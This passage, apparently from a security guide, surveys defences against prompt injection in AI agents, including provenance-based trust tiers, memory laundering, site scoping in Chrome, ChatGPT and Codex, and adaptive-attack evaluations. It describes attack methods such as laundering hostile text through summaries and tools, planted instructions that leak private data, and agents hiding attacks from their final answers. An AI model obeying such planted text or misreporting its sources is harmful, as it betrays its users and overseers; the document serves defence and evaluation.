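These results all depend on correct labels. In this context, laundering means passing a stranger's text through something trusted so that it ends up in a higher tier than it deserves. Louck describes three ways to do it:

- The agent summarises a hostile page and saves the summary as its own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied, as when the availability service repeats a hotel's description.
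- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it appears to have independent support.

The last of these works on people too, and some models are badly prone to it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models sets of five pages about invented subjects. Every page in a set repeated the same claim, which went back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum guess. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, while the other five, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5%. In a harder version, all the pages had the same neutral style, and only their citations showed whether they shared a source. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively when the citations changed.

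Even when a model recognizes a weak source, its summary may leave that judgement out. GPT-4o correctly flagged the weak source in 97 of 100 cases, but when the next step received only its written summary, 76 of 100 answers still described the claim as established. Adding GPT-4o's own verdict as a separate label reduced that to three of 100. With correct labels from a stronger model, four older OpenAI models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all of 384 well-supported ones. They also followed wrong labels in 159 of 164 cases. A provenance label should therefore be passed in its own field, not within the summary. Whoever assigns the label needs more checking than the models that read it.

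### Fixing authority when the text arrives

Louck's remedy is for the software to record each memory's content, origin, scope, time of writing and the most it may justify when the memory is written. Later rewording can never raise the memory's authority. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer. Text from an untrusted source can't justify anything, but the agent may still show it with its source. Anything made from untrusted text stays untrusted. If the agent passes untrusted text to a trusted tool, the result is untrusted too, because the software can't track what happens inside the tool.

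Before an action such as a payment, a check outside the model looks at the detail that matters, for example the payee:

1. If no untrusted memory pushed the agent towards that payee, allow the payment.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the payee, allow it.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact payment, allow it once.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Two sources are independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data. A supplier register and a bank's confirmation service might qualify, but three copies of one web page would not. The user's authorisation covers a particular tool, payee and amount, so it lapses if any of these changes.

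Louck compared this design with four alternatives on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages show how often the attacker's action went ahead:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the memory's content | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links between memories | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking data within one session, assuming that stored memories are clean | 84% | 68% |
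| Authority fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

Every version allowed all the legitimate actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. Louck's design sent legitimate but unconfirmed actions from outside sources to the user for approval, which would often include actions involving a hotel that the company has never used. Nobody has measured how often two independent sources exist in practice, so we don't know how many requests employees would face. If the requests are frequent, people may start approving them without looking.

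Louck wrote the versions of the competing defences, so the comparison is better evidence about the types of defence than about any product. The new design's record of no successful attacks is more convincing, because it also held in 96 trials on the memory program mem0, where the undefended agent made the payment or took the other action the attacker wanted half the time. When the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded until Louck raised the number of sources required to three.

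### What the 3,270 states prove

Louck also analysed the design mathematically. A defence D gives each memory a level of authority: untrusted, agent or trusted, from lowest to highest. Louck calls a defence malleable if some memory x and some laundering step L exist for which:

D(L(x)) > D(x)

In other words, rewording or repeating a memory can raise its authority without consent from the user or a trusted source. The safety property is that no untrusted memory ever justifies an important action unless enough independent sources or the user have approved it. Louck's three theorems concern a small model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts:

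- Any defence that decides from a memory's content, or from links that changes in the content can break, is malleable and allows a forbidden action.
- Without a record of origin made at the time of writing, a forbidden action is possible.
- If authority depends on the recorded origin, and only independent trusted sources or the user can raise it, no forbidden action is possible.

The reasoning behind the first theorem is simple. If a laundered memory reads exactly like a harmless one, a check that sees only the text must treat them alike. (A check that refused everything would escape the theorem, but nobody could use it.)

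For the third theorem, a program called a model checker examined all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two confirming sources. It found no forbidden action, so within those limits no sequence of writing, paraphrasing and approving gets around the gate.

A real agent has thousands of memories, so Louck needed to extend the result beyond the small model. The checker started from every state of that model that satisfies the safety conditions, including states the agent could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks those conditions. Louck then argues by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference to any step. The argument looks sound, because paraphrasing changes only text that the gate never reads. A full machine-checked proof for stores of any size remains to be done.

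The larger gap is between the model and a working product. In the model, the gate checks the same condition that defines safety, so it could hardly fail the test. The model also assumes that every origin label is correct. A real program has to work out which memory supplied a payee's name, and in some of Louck's experiments it did so by matching text, which an attacker could evade by changing the wording. An agent might also assemble an account number from fragments of several memories. The 3,270 states don't show how often these problems would occur.

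### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage, published a month earlier, also follows a memory's ancestry and checks actions outside the model. It signs each memory cryptographically to show who wrote it, then records which earlier memories influenced it and how strongly. Its trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so higher numbers are riskier. A new memory c takes the riskiest level among its strong parents:

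trust(c) = max trust(p), over parents p with w(p, c) > threshold

The weight w(p, c), from 0 to 1, estimates how strongly the memory p influenced c. In the simplest setting, every text the agent had in view gets a weight of 1. In another, a language model scores the influence, so notes that barely used an outside page don't get the riskier label.

If no parent's weight reaches the threshold, MemLineage treats the new memory as trusted. That makes the system easier to use, but an attacker can try to keep an external parent's weight below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.3, an external parent with a weight of 0.5 passed on its label, but one with a weight of 0.2 didn't, and the action went ahead. Long chains of summaries can also remove the label. If the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and each further summary multiplies it by 0.7, the weight at the fifth step is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about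 0.22, so the label is lost even if the stranger's claim has survived intact.

A strict mode stops these cases by lowering the threshold and refusing sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no recorded parent. Ouyang and Hou tested it on four harmless tasks, and it blocked one, in which the agent acted on a reminder the user had saved directly.

In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while checking signatures alone stopped one. In tests with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In six banking tasks from AgentDojo, the attack succeeded once without the defence and never with it. The live-model tests were so small that MemLineage could still have a failure rate of several percent.

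Louck argues that MemLineage's links are malleable. When Louck tested an imitation of this type of defence, laundering succeeded 78% of the time through a summary and 74% through a trusted tool. Refusing whenever the link was unclear stopped laundering through summaries but not through the tool, and it blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin. Those figures assume that the laundering has already broken the link. MemLineage's simplest setting would probably keep the label on an ordinary summary, because it counts everything in view. In that setting the two designs are similar, but Louck's never estimates influence and treats a tool's output as no safer than its input. That is the better default for payments, since a wrong guess about influence could do more harm than an extra confirmation.

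A reviewer can test for laundering with the harmless coded fact from the memory test. The agent summarises a page containing the fact and saves the summary, passes the fact through a trusted tool, and reads it on three pages that copy one another. After each step, the reviewer checks that the stored label still shows the lowest tier.

### A tier marks a channel

A correct label shows how a text arrived and perhaps who wrote it, but not whether it is true. The forum comment about the hotel's payment site might be true, and the finance team's policy might contain a mistake. Tiers are still useful because strangers have more opportunity to plant lies than the finance team does.

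Trust tiers can also be too coarse. Lee and colleagues built their colour labels for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. They tested attacks by a hostile script, such as a compromised advertiser's code, running on a legitimate site. Hostile text in a tool's description succeeded in 69 of 80 trials with no defence and 71 of 80 with the labels alone. For text in a tool's output, successes fell only from 42 to 38. Nobody could forge the browser's labels, but the hostile script shared an origin with the site's own code, so its tools also counted as trusted. Having a second model with no tools read the text first cut successes to zero for descriptions and two for outputs, although an attacker who adapted to that check could usually get past it.

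The booking site in the hotel example has the same weakness. If the assistant labels everything on the site as trusted, it trusts guests' reviews and hotels' descriptions as much as the site's own prices. The operator should assign a tier to each of these parts if the page or tool provides them as separate fields. If it doesn't, the operator should give the whole page the tier of its least trusted writer.

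Almost all the useful information this assistant can find about a new hotel comes from tier 1. Karunanidhi describes the store where all the true evidence was untrusted as a constructed worst case, but an agent that researches on the web routinely works in similar conditions. If its search heavily penalized untrusted sources, it would retrieve mostly the company's own files and very little about hotels. Ranking should therefore give tiers little or no weight when the task depends on outside information.

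The check on payments can be much stricter, because the assistant needs few details to make a payment and can ask the employee about any of them. This check would stop a forum comment from redirecting the money. But neither it nor a separate browser for research would protect the choice of hotel, because Louck's design deliberately leaves answers alone.

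## Limiting which sources the agent may reach

Trust tiers take effect only after the agent has read a text, so a comment on a forum can still influence which hotel it chooses. Retrieval scoping, the other main remedy, prevents this by keeping the agent from opening sources like the forum, but the agent then also loses any useful information in them.

### Five choices, from tightest to loosest

Suppose the employee again asks for three nights in Leeds and attaches the travel policy and the conference invitation. With no limits, the assistant reads the attachments (9 writers) and ten web pages (122 writers). To count the writers again under tighter limits, suppose the two booking sites carry 20 of the 50 reviews and posts, and four of the 12 outside companies supply those sites' adverts and maps. Each writer appears only once, and the assistant can't search mail or recall old sessions.

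| What the assistant may read | Writers behind one run | Who could have written to it | What the assistant can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attachments | 9 | The same 9 | Check prices or make a booking |
| The attachments and a fixed list of two booking sites | 85 | Anyone who can list a hotel or post a review on either site | Use hotels' own sites, forums or other booking sites |
| Sites judged relevant to the task, with unrelated frames hidden | 119 | Anyone who can publish or post on a page that looks relevant | Use a site that the software wrongly rejects |
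| Stored copies of any page | 131 | Anyone who wrote on a page before the search service copied it | See current prices or make a booking |
| The open web | 131 | Anyone who can publish or post on a page | – |

Reading only the attachments is enough for checking an invoice against a policy, but not for booking a hotel.

The choice of sites on a fixed list matters more than their number. If the company listed only three hotel chains with which it has agreed rates, and their sites published no guest reviews, only the chains and their suppliers would write the web content the assistant reads. But the assistant would have nowhere else to look if those hotels were full. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends strict site lists and gives the example of an agent copying customer records from one named system to another, a task that suits such a list. A hotel search is harder to fit to a list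 because part of the job is finding hotels the company doesn't know.

In this example, judging sources by relevance excludes few of the people whose text the agent might read, since a forum thread about Leeds hotels is relevant. It is more useful for keeping the agent away from sites unrelated to the booking, such as the employee's bank or the company's payroll system.

Stored copies prevent an attacker from changing a page while the agent is working. But they also preserve any hostile text that was on the page when the service copied it, perhaps long after a moderator has deleted the original.

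Any of these limits can fail if it covers only the web, because mail and old notes bring in writers of their own.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google announced a limit based on relevance in December 2025. As Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list. On read-writable origins, it may also click and type. The process works as follows:

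1. The planner, which is the model that chooses each step, proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A separate gate decides which of them are relevant to the user's task and which list each one joins. The gate sees no untrusted web content, so an attacker can't address it directly through a page.
3. Chrome passes the planner content only from listed origins. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an unrelated advert, the model doesn't receive it.
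4. When the planner wants to visit a new origin, a checking model must approve it before Chrome opens the page. The same model checks the destination if a page tries to move the browser to a new origin by itself.
5. If the planner wrote the address, ordinary software also checks that it is a known public one. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could put private data into an invented address and leak it just by opening the page.

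For the hotel booking, the forum and review page might be read-only, while the booking site would be read-writable. A hostile review could still influence the recommendation, but it couldn't make the agent fill in a form at the employee's bank.

The first release tracked only the read-writable list. This limited where a hijacked agent could act, but it did not stop anyone from writing text the agent might read. Consistent with this, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in tests about two months later that Chrome's agent still read frames from other origins.

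Google has since described more controls for companies, including labels in the browser history for pages an agent opened in the background and rules that stop agents from transferring sensitive data. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task but didn't mention the read-only list, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces that list. A company that depends on the list can check with the test page described earlier.

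### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a blunter limit that users or administrators can switch on. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched in February for business, education and healthcare plans and became available for personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. ChatGPT can still browse, but only stored copies of pages.

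Opening a live page can leak data through its address, whereas reading a stored copy sends nothing outside OpenAI's network. This closes one way for data to leave, but the model can still read hostile text. OpenAI warns in its current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

Apps connected to ChatGPT can still leak data. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them, so an administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps, and against letting even a trusted app write anything an attacker might see. Lockdown Mode also leaves memory unchanged, and personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. A false memory saved from a stored page might therefore affect a later chat in which ChatGPT can again reach outside services.

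Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, thought Lockdown Mode looked really good. It mainly removes the way to send data out, which is one part of the combination Willison had warned about. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that ChatGPT also loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. In the hotel example, it could suggest hotels from old pages but couldn't check tonight's price or make the booking.

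### Site lists in Codex

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, which has its own controls. In the cloud version, setup scripts can use the whole internet to install software, but the agent then starts with internet access off. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how developers can permit every site, write their own list of permitted sites, or start from a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers often need. They can also block requests that submit information and allow only those that normally just fetch it.

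On a developer's own computer, network access is also off by default. Developers can easily misconfigure it, because turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also enables the separate feature that enforces the site list. Web search has its own setting and normally uses an index of stored results. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that using stored results reduces exposure to injections, but it advises users to still treat them as untrusted.

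GitHub also puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall by default, and gives leaks of code and other sensitive information as the reason. These controls limit reading and sending to different degrees:

| Control | Limits what the agent reads? | Limits where it can send data? |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's read-only list, as designed | Yes, by origin | Partly, because the agent can't open unlisted pages |
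| Chrome's read-writable list | No | Yes, for clicking and typing |
| Stored pages in Lockdown Mode | Only to pages in the store | Yes, for browsing |
| Site list in Codex | Yes, by domain | Yes, to the same domains |
| Fetch-only requests in Codex | No | Partly, because an address can still carry data |

A company should set separate limits on which sites an agent may read and which it may submit information to. An agent that researches suppliers may need to read hundreds of sites but submit nothing to any of them. An agent that files expenses may need to submit a form to one site and read nothing else on the web.

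### A same-origin policy for agents

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, present SOPGuard, a program that lets the agent read any site but asks the user before the agent types one site's data into another. (This Wang is not the author of the seller study.) SOPGuard is less restrictive than the proposal from Trail of Bits.

SOPGuard labels each text with its origin when the agent reads it. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the program asks the agent which earlier texts it used and combines their labels:

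O(x) = ⋃ O(d), over the texts d used to write x

Before the agent types a value into a page, SOPGuard compares the value's origin labels with the page's origin. If any label names a different origin, the user must approve the entry. Suppose the assistant averages prices from two hotels' sites and is about to enter the result in an expenses form. The average carries both hotels' labels, so the employee would be asked to approve the entry.

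To test whether such limits are needed, Wang and colleagues built ten kinds of pages containing private information, such as email and banking, and five kinds on which an attacker might collect data, such as Reddit threads and Google Forms. The agent handled private information on one page, then visited a second that contained hidden instructions to disclose it. The attack worked in 99 of 150 trials on ChatGPT Atlas. On BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks succeeded in 3–42% of trials on the Reddit pages, depending on the kind of private data. Automatically refining the attacks raised the range to 31–73%.

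Data also leaked with no attacker involved. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the page and type the summary into that page, it copied private data out of the frame every time. It did not leak data when it visited the two sites one after the other with no injected text.

SOPGuard stopped all these leaks on BrowserOS. It had no statistically detectable effect on how well the browser did its ordinary tasks, and it increased running time by 2% to 6%. However, the attacks in this test all tried to move data from one site to another, which is what SOPGuard is designed to detect.

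### Strangers on an allowed site

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a wider range of attacks, using 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Nearly half of the attacks stayed within one site, and half aimed to make the agent take an unauthorised action rather than leak data. When a planted instruction reached the model, the test software usually replaced the model's response with the actions the attacker wanted. The results therefore show what each defence stops when the model does not resist.

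Under those conditions, between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was about 58%, compared with 96% with no defence. In one case, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile there. SOPGuard never prompted for approval, because the data hadn't left the site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. Yet SOPGuard interrupted every run of a harmless task in which the agent checked a discount on one site against the normal price on another.

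A list of allowed sites has the same weakness. Codex's preset list includes github.com, where anyone with an account can report a bug in a public project. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report containing a command that sends part of a project's history to an outside server. The list would let Codex read the report and could block the request to the outside server, but it wouldn't stop Codex from following other instructions in the report that needed only GitHub.

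*ceLLMate* (2025) limits what an agent may do on an allowed site by checking each request the browser sends. For example, it could let the assistant search a booking site but not change the account's password. The site's developers must supply a map showing what each request does. Zverev and colleagues note that *ceLLMate* doesn't check whether a stranger's text influenced a permitted request, so a review might still affect which room the assistant books.

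*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) applies limits within a page without help from the page's operator. Before the agent sees the page, a model given only the user's task selects the kinds of content the task requires. Cancelling a booking, for instance, doesn't require guests' reviews, so the software removes them. If the task does require reviews, the agent can read them but can't click or type in that part of the page. A second check identifies which buttons and forms the task requires, and software disables the rest.

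Villa and Tan tested this with three kinds of hostile pop-up and an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. The average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. The program works from a page's text and structure, so it doesn't cover instructions hidden in images. It also can't stop a fake review from influencing a task that requires the agent to read reviews.

### When an injection can influence the gate

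A gate protects the agent only if an attacker can't affect the gate's decisions. Suppose the hotel assistant reads the forum comment about a new payment site and then asks to open that site. If the gate reads the whole conversation, the comment becomes part of the evidence for allowing the site.

Chrome's gate avoids this because it receives no web content. But the planner has read the comment and can propose the site, and the gate may well classify an address containing the words "Leeds" and "hotels" as relevant. Parker describes the related model that vets Chrome's actions as safe from being poisoned "directly from the web", which does not rule out indirect influence.

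SOPGuard is more directly exposed to the problem because it asks the agent which sources it used. Wang and colleagues wrote injections meant to make the agent name only the current page, so that data taken from elsewhere would appear to belong there. Handwritten injections made almost no difference, while automatically refined ones raised the rate of leaks slightly but needed many more attempts. An attack has to make the agent both steal the data and misreport its source, which is harder than doing either alone, though the researchers accept that someone may find a better method.

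Villa and Tan measured how often their checks might expose the model to an attacker's text. For each button or form field, the model sees only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of content from strangers, 1,086 contained something the agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those, an earlier heading or label indicated that a stranger's text was coming. The remaining 94, about 0.1% of the sample, were mostly ordinary links. An attacker who understands the method could look for sites with this layout, so the share of successful attacks could be higher.

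Another option is to write the list before the agent reads anything. *ClawGuard* (2026) has a model draw up the allowed sites from the developer's instructions and the user's request alone. The forum comment would arrive too late to change the list. But a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button could still affect it, because it arrives as the user's own request. The model also has to predict which sites the task will need, and the assistant couldn't visit the site of a promising hotel it found later unless someone extended the list.

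### How much usefulness the limits cost

*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that companies already restrict agents to approved websites, whereas an unrestricted agent can try another site or a search engine when it gets stuck. An early version of the web agent in *WebFovea* (2026) got 58% of its correct answers through shortcuts such as querying a data service directly or using a search engine. It might have found some of those answers without the shortcuts, so restricting it to a site list would not necessarily eliminate all of them.

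Studies of more selective limits found smaller losses:

| Source | Limit tested | Model | Score without the limit | Score with it | Utility retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villa and Tan | Content and buttons outside the task | GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 26.6% | 89% |
| Wang and colleagues | Approval before data crosses sites | GPT-5.4 | 32.8% | 32.4% | 99% |
| Zverev and colleagues | Trusted sites with labelled content | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 95% |
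| Zverev and colleagues | Trusted sites with labelled content | GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 88% |
| Zverev and colleagues | Trusted sites with labelled content | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 115% |

The tasks differ between studies, so the table can't show which limit is best. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the limit partly because hiding passwords from the main model avoided some refusals by its provider's safety filter. None of these tests measured a plain list of allowed sites, the limit companies are most likely to use.

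Hiding strangers' text can make an agent less useful than the method's first test suggested. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reported that an agent kept its usefulness when a second model read the hidden text and answered questions about it, at up to 1.84 times the cost. When Zverev and colleagues ran that method on their own tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 68% of them, versus 91% when it could see everything. The second model could pass on only limited answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, which weren't enough for some tasks.

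### Combining scoping with trust tiers

| | Scoping | Trust tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Any text from an excluded source, including plausible false claims | Low-tier text from justifying a payment or other sensitive action |
| What it misses | Strangers who can write on an allowed site | False claims in an answer, and text with the wrong label |
| What it depends on | A sound list or gate, enforced by software | A record of each text's source that survives summaries and tools |
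| What it costs | Everything useful in the excluded sources | Requests for approval, and honest evidence if tiers affect ranking |

Scoping protects better than tiers when the company knows in advance which sources a task needs. The agent can't pass off untrusted text as trustworthy if it never receives that text, and nobody has to judge whether the text is true. Tiers are more useful when the agent has to read strangers' text, as it does when comparing unfamiliar hotels.

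SPIDES, the defence that Zverev and colleagues propose, combines the two. The user lists trusted sites, and their operators label which parts of each page they can vouch for and who may see any private content. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted. The agent sees a placeholder instead of untrusted text. It can have a second model, which has no tools, process the hidden text, or it can reveal the text to itself. If it reveals the text, the software assumes that a stranger may have influenced all its later decisions, and the user must approve any click on a trusted site.

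SPIDES stopped every attack in the tests, including those confined to a single site. It needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. The researchers assumed a user who always recognises a dangerous request, which real employees won't always do. SPIDES also treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy, so if a booking site's guest reviews weren't labelled, SPIDES would trust them as much as text written by the site's staff.

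Adding reading limits to the separate research browser described earlier can give the hotel assistant some of the same benefit without new labels from website operators. In the first session, the assistant could read any relevant site, from stored copies where possible, but no company mail or files. Everything it found would stay in tier 1. Once the employee had chosen a hotel, a new session could read only the travel policy, the supplier register and that hotel's own site.

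Far fewer people can write text that the second session reads, but only if the first session doesn't pass on a page of notes from its reading. The first session should instead pass on a few separate details, such as the hotel's name, web address and quoted price. The web address needs particular care because it determines which site the second session trusts, and it may have come from the forum. The assistant should take the address from the supplier register or ask the employee to confirm it.

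## Testing the defences and deciding what the agent may do

The hotel assistant now has tiers for its sources and limits on what each session may read. The company still has to test whether these defences work against someone trying to get around them, and how much useful work the assistant can do with them in place.

### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tasks, pages or emails that a defence blocks. A tester also needs to count the ordinary tasks that the agent completes with the defence on, both with and without an attack. The utility retained is either count divided by the number of tasks the agent completes with no defence and no attack.

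Suppose a reviewer runs 100 harmless bookings, then repeats them with a planted instruction to pay a different account. The figures are illustrative:

| Version of the assistant | Attacks that succeed | Harmless bookings blocked by mistake | Bookings completed, no attack | Bookings completed correctly, under attack | Utility retained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 | 0 | 90 | 62 | 69% |
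| Filter that discards any page containing an instruction | 1 | 72 | 18 | 17 | 19% |
| Check of the payee against the supplier register | 3 | 6 | 84 | 81 | 90% |

The filter has the lowest attack success rate, stopping 99% of attacks. But it also blocks most of the pages the assistant needs, because hotel sites are full of harmless instructions, such as asking guests to phone ahead. Karunanidhi's heavier trust weight did similar damage when all the true evidence came from untrusted sources. The payee check is a much better defence than the filter, even though it lets two more attacks through.

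False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. If one web page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in the Common Crawl study, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real injection, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

Some defences end the whole session when they detect an attack. Anyone who can plant a crude injection can then stop the assistant from working, and only measuring its performance under attack will reveal this. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defence that stops only the offending process and lets the agent plan another way to finish. Argus runs in the core of the operating system, where it checks the files, programs and network connections that the agent uses. Across four models, it had a defence success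 rate of 61.1% to 100% and kept task utility between 96.8% and 98.4%. A payment to the wrong hotel would probably look like an ordinary network connection at that level, so Argus suits coding agents better than this assistant.

To judge whether an attack succeeded, testers should check what the agent did, for example by looking at the records of a dummy payment service. The agent's own account is poor evidence because a hijacked agent may not mention the attack.

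### Why fixed test sets mislead

Since AgentDojo came out in 2024, researchers have reused its stock attacks to test new defences. This makes the results easy to compare, but they are little help in predicting how well a defence would stop a new attack. Developers can train a model on known attacks or tune a filter to catch them, and a real attacker will write different ones. Recent models also resist old attacks so well that the scores no longer separate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older injection tests for this reason.

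A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it is weak evidence of security. A near-zero attack success rate may even be a warning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

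The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published its results in October 2025. It attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen for that defence. Its software proposed attack texts, scored the results, kept the most promising and used them to write the next batch. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

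Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's stock attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. After the attackers adapted, ten defences against prompt injection performed as follows:

| Defence | How it works | One way past it | Success after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Automated search for wording that worked | Over 95% |
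| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Presenting the attack as a step the request needed | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Imitating the developer's instructions | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Automated search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Wording the attack like routine company policy | Over 90% |
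| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Automated search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Redefining the user's task | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different request and compares its tool calls | Making the attack inactive in the second run | 95% |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. RPO failed 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100%.

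Knowing how the defence worked helped attackers, but automated search still succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge. On a set of scenarios that both attempted, the human contestants together broke every one, while automated search broke 69%.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, however much computing that took, so their results don't show what an attack would cost a real criminal. Their software also received feedback that an outsider might not get, such as a detector's confidence score. All 12 defences rely on a model to resist or recognise hostile text, so the results are strong evidence against relying on filters and training alone, but they don't show how well an attacker would do against ordinary software that blocks payments to unregistered accounts.

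A company can run a smaller version of this test on the hotel assistant. The testers plant text by the same routes as in the marked-document test, with harmless goals such as getting the assistant to pay a dummy account or reveal a made-up booking code. They should know exactly how the defences work. The company decides the number of attempts in advance, say 200 per goal, and reports both the overall success rate and how many attempts the first success took. If nobody succeeds, how much that shows depends on how hard the testers tried.

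### Figures from contests and system cards

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests with support from AI labs and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

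Even at 0.5%, the contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on it also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, succeeded with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, since scores on a hard science test were only weakly linked to resistance, and that link could have been due to chance.

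Conditions favoured the attackers in some ways, since they could read the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, each attack had only one turn to work, and most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off.

The labs' system cards, which report safety tests for each new model, contain more recent figures. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that it resisted 99.79% of automated indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the model before it. On 1,810 attacks from two of Gray Swan's 2026 contests, in an average of 8.5% of scenarios GPT-6 Astra failed at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5 as 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both companies have released newer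 models since.

In the contest paper, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model in the contest. Of these, 45% succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its Gemini 3 Pro, both of which are now old models.

| Model | Attacks | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by contestants | Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% |
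| Gemini 3 Pro | Replays of past successes | Attacks that succeeded | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written by OpenAI's automated attacker | Queries in which the attack succeeded | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's curated set | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser tests | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% |

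Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both have an attack success rate of 8.5%, but this doesn't mean they are equally secure. Gemini's rate is per attempt and includes many clumsy attacks by beginners. GPT-6 Astra's allows 15 attempts, using attacks that had already worked on other models.

The attacker used in a test matters as much as which percentage is reported. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's evaluations for the 0.21% result, so that figure may partly reflect the model's training against the same attacker. The two results for 15 attempts are the closest to comparable, but OpenAI tested a version with extra safeguards, and Gray Swan's collection of attacks changes as it runs new contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. Results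 from that bounty should be more useful to a buyer than tests of a model on its own.

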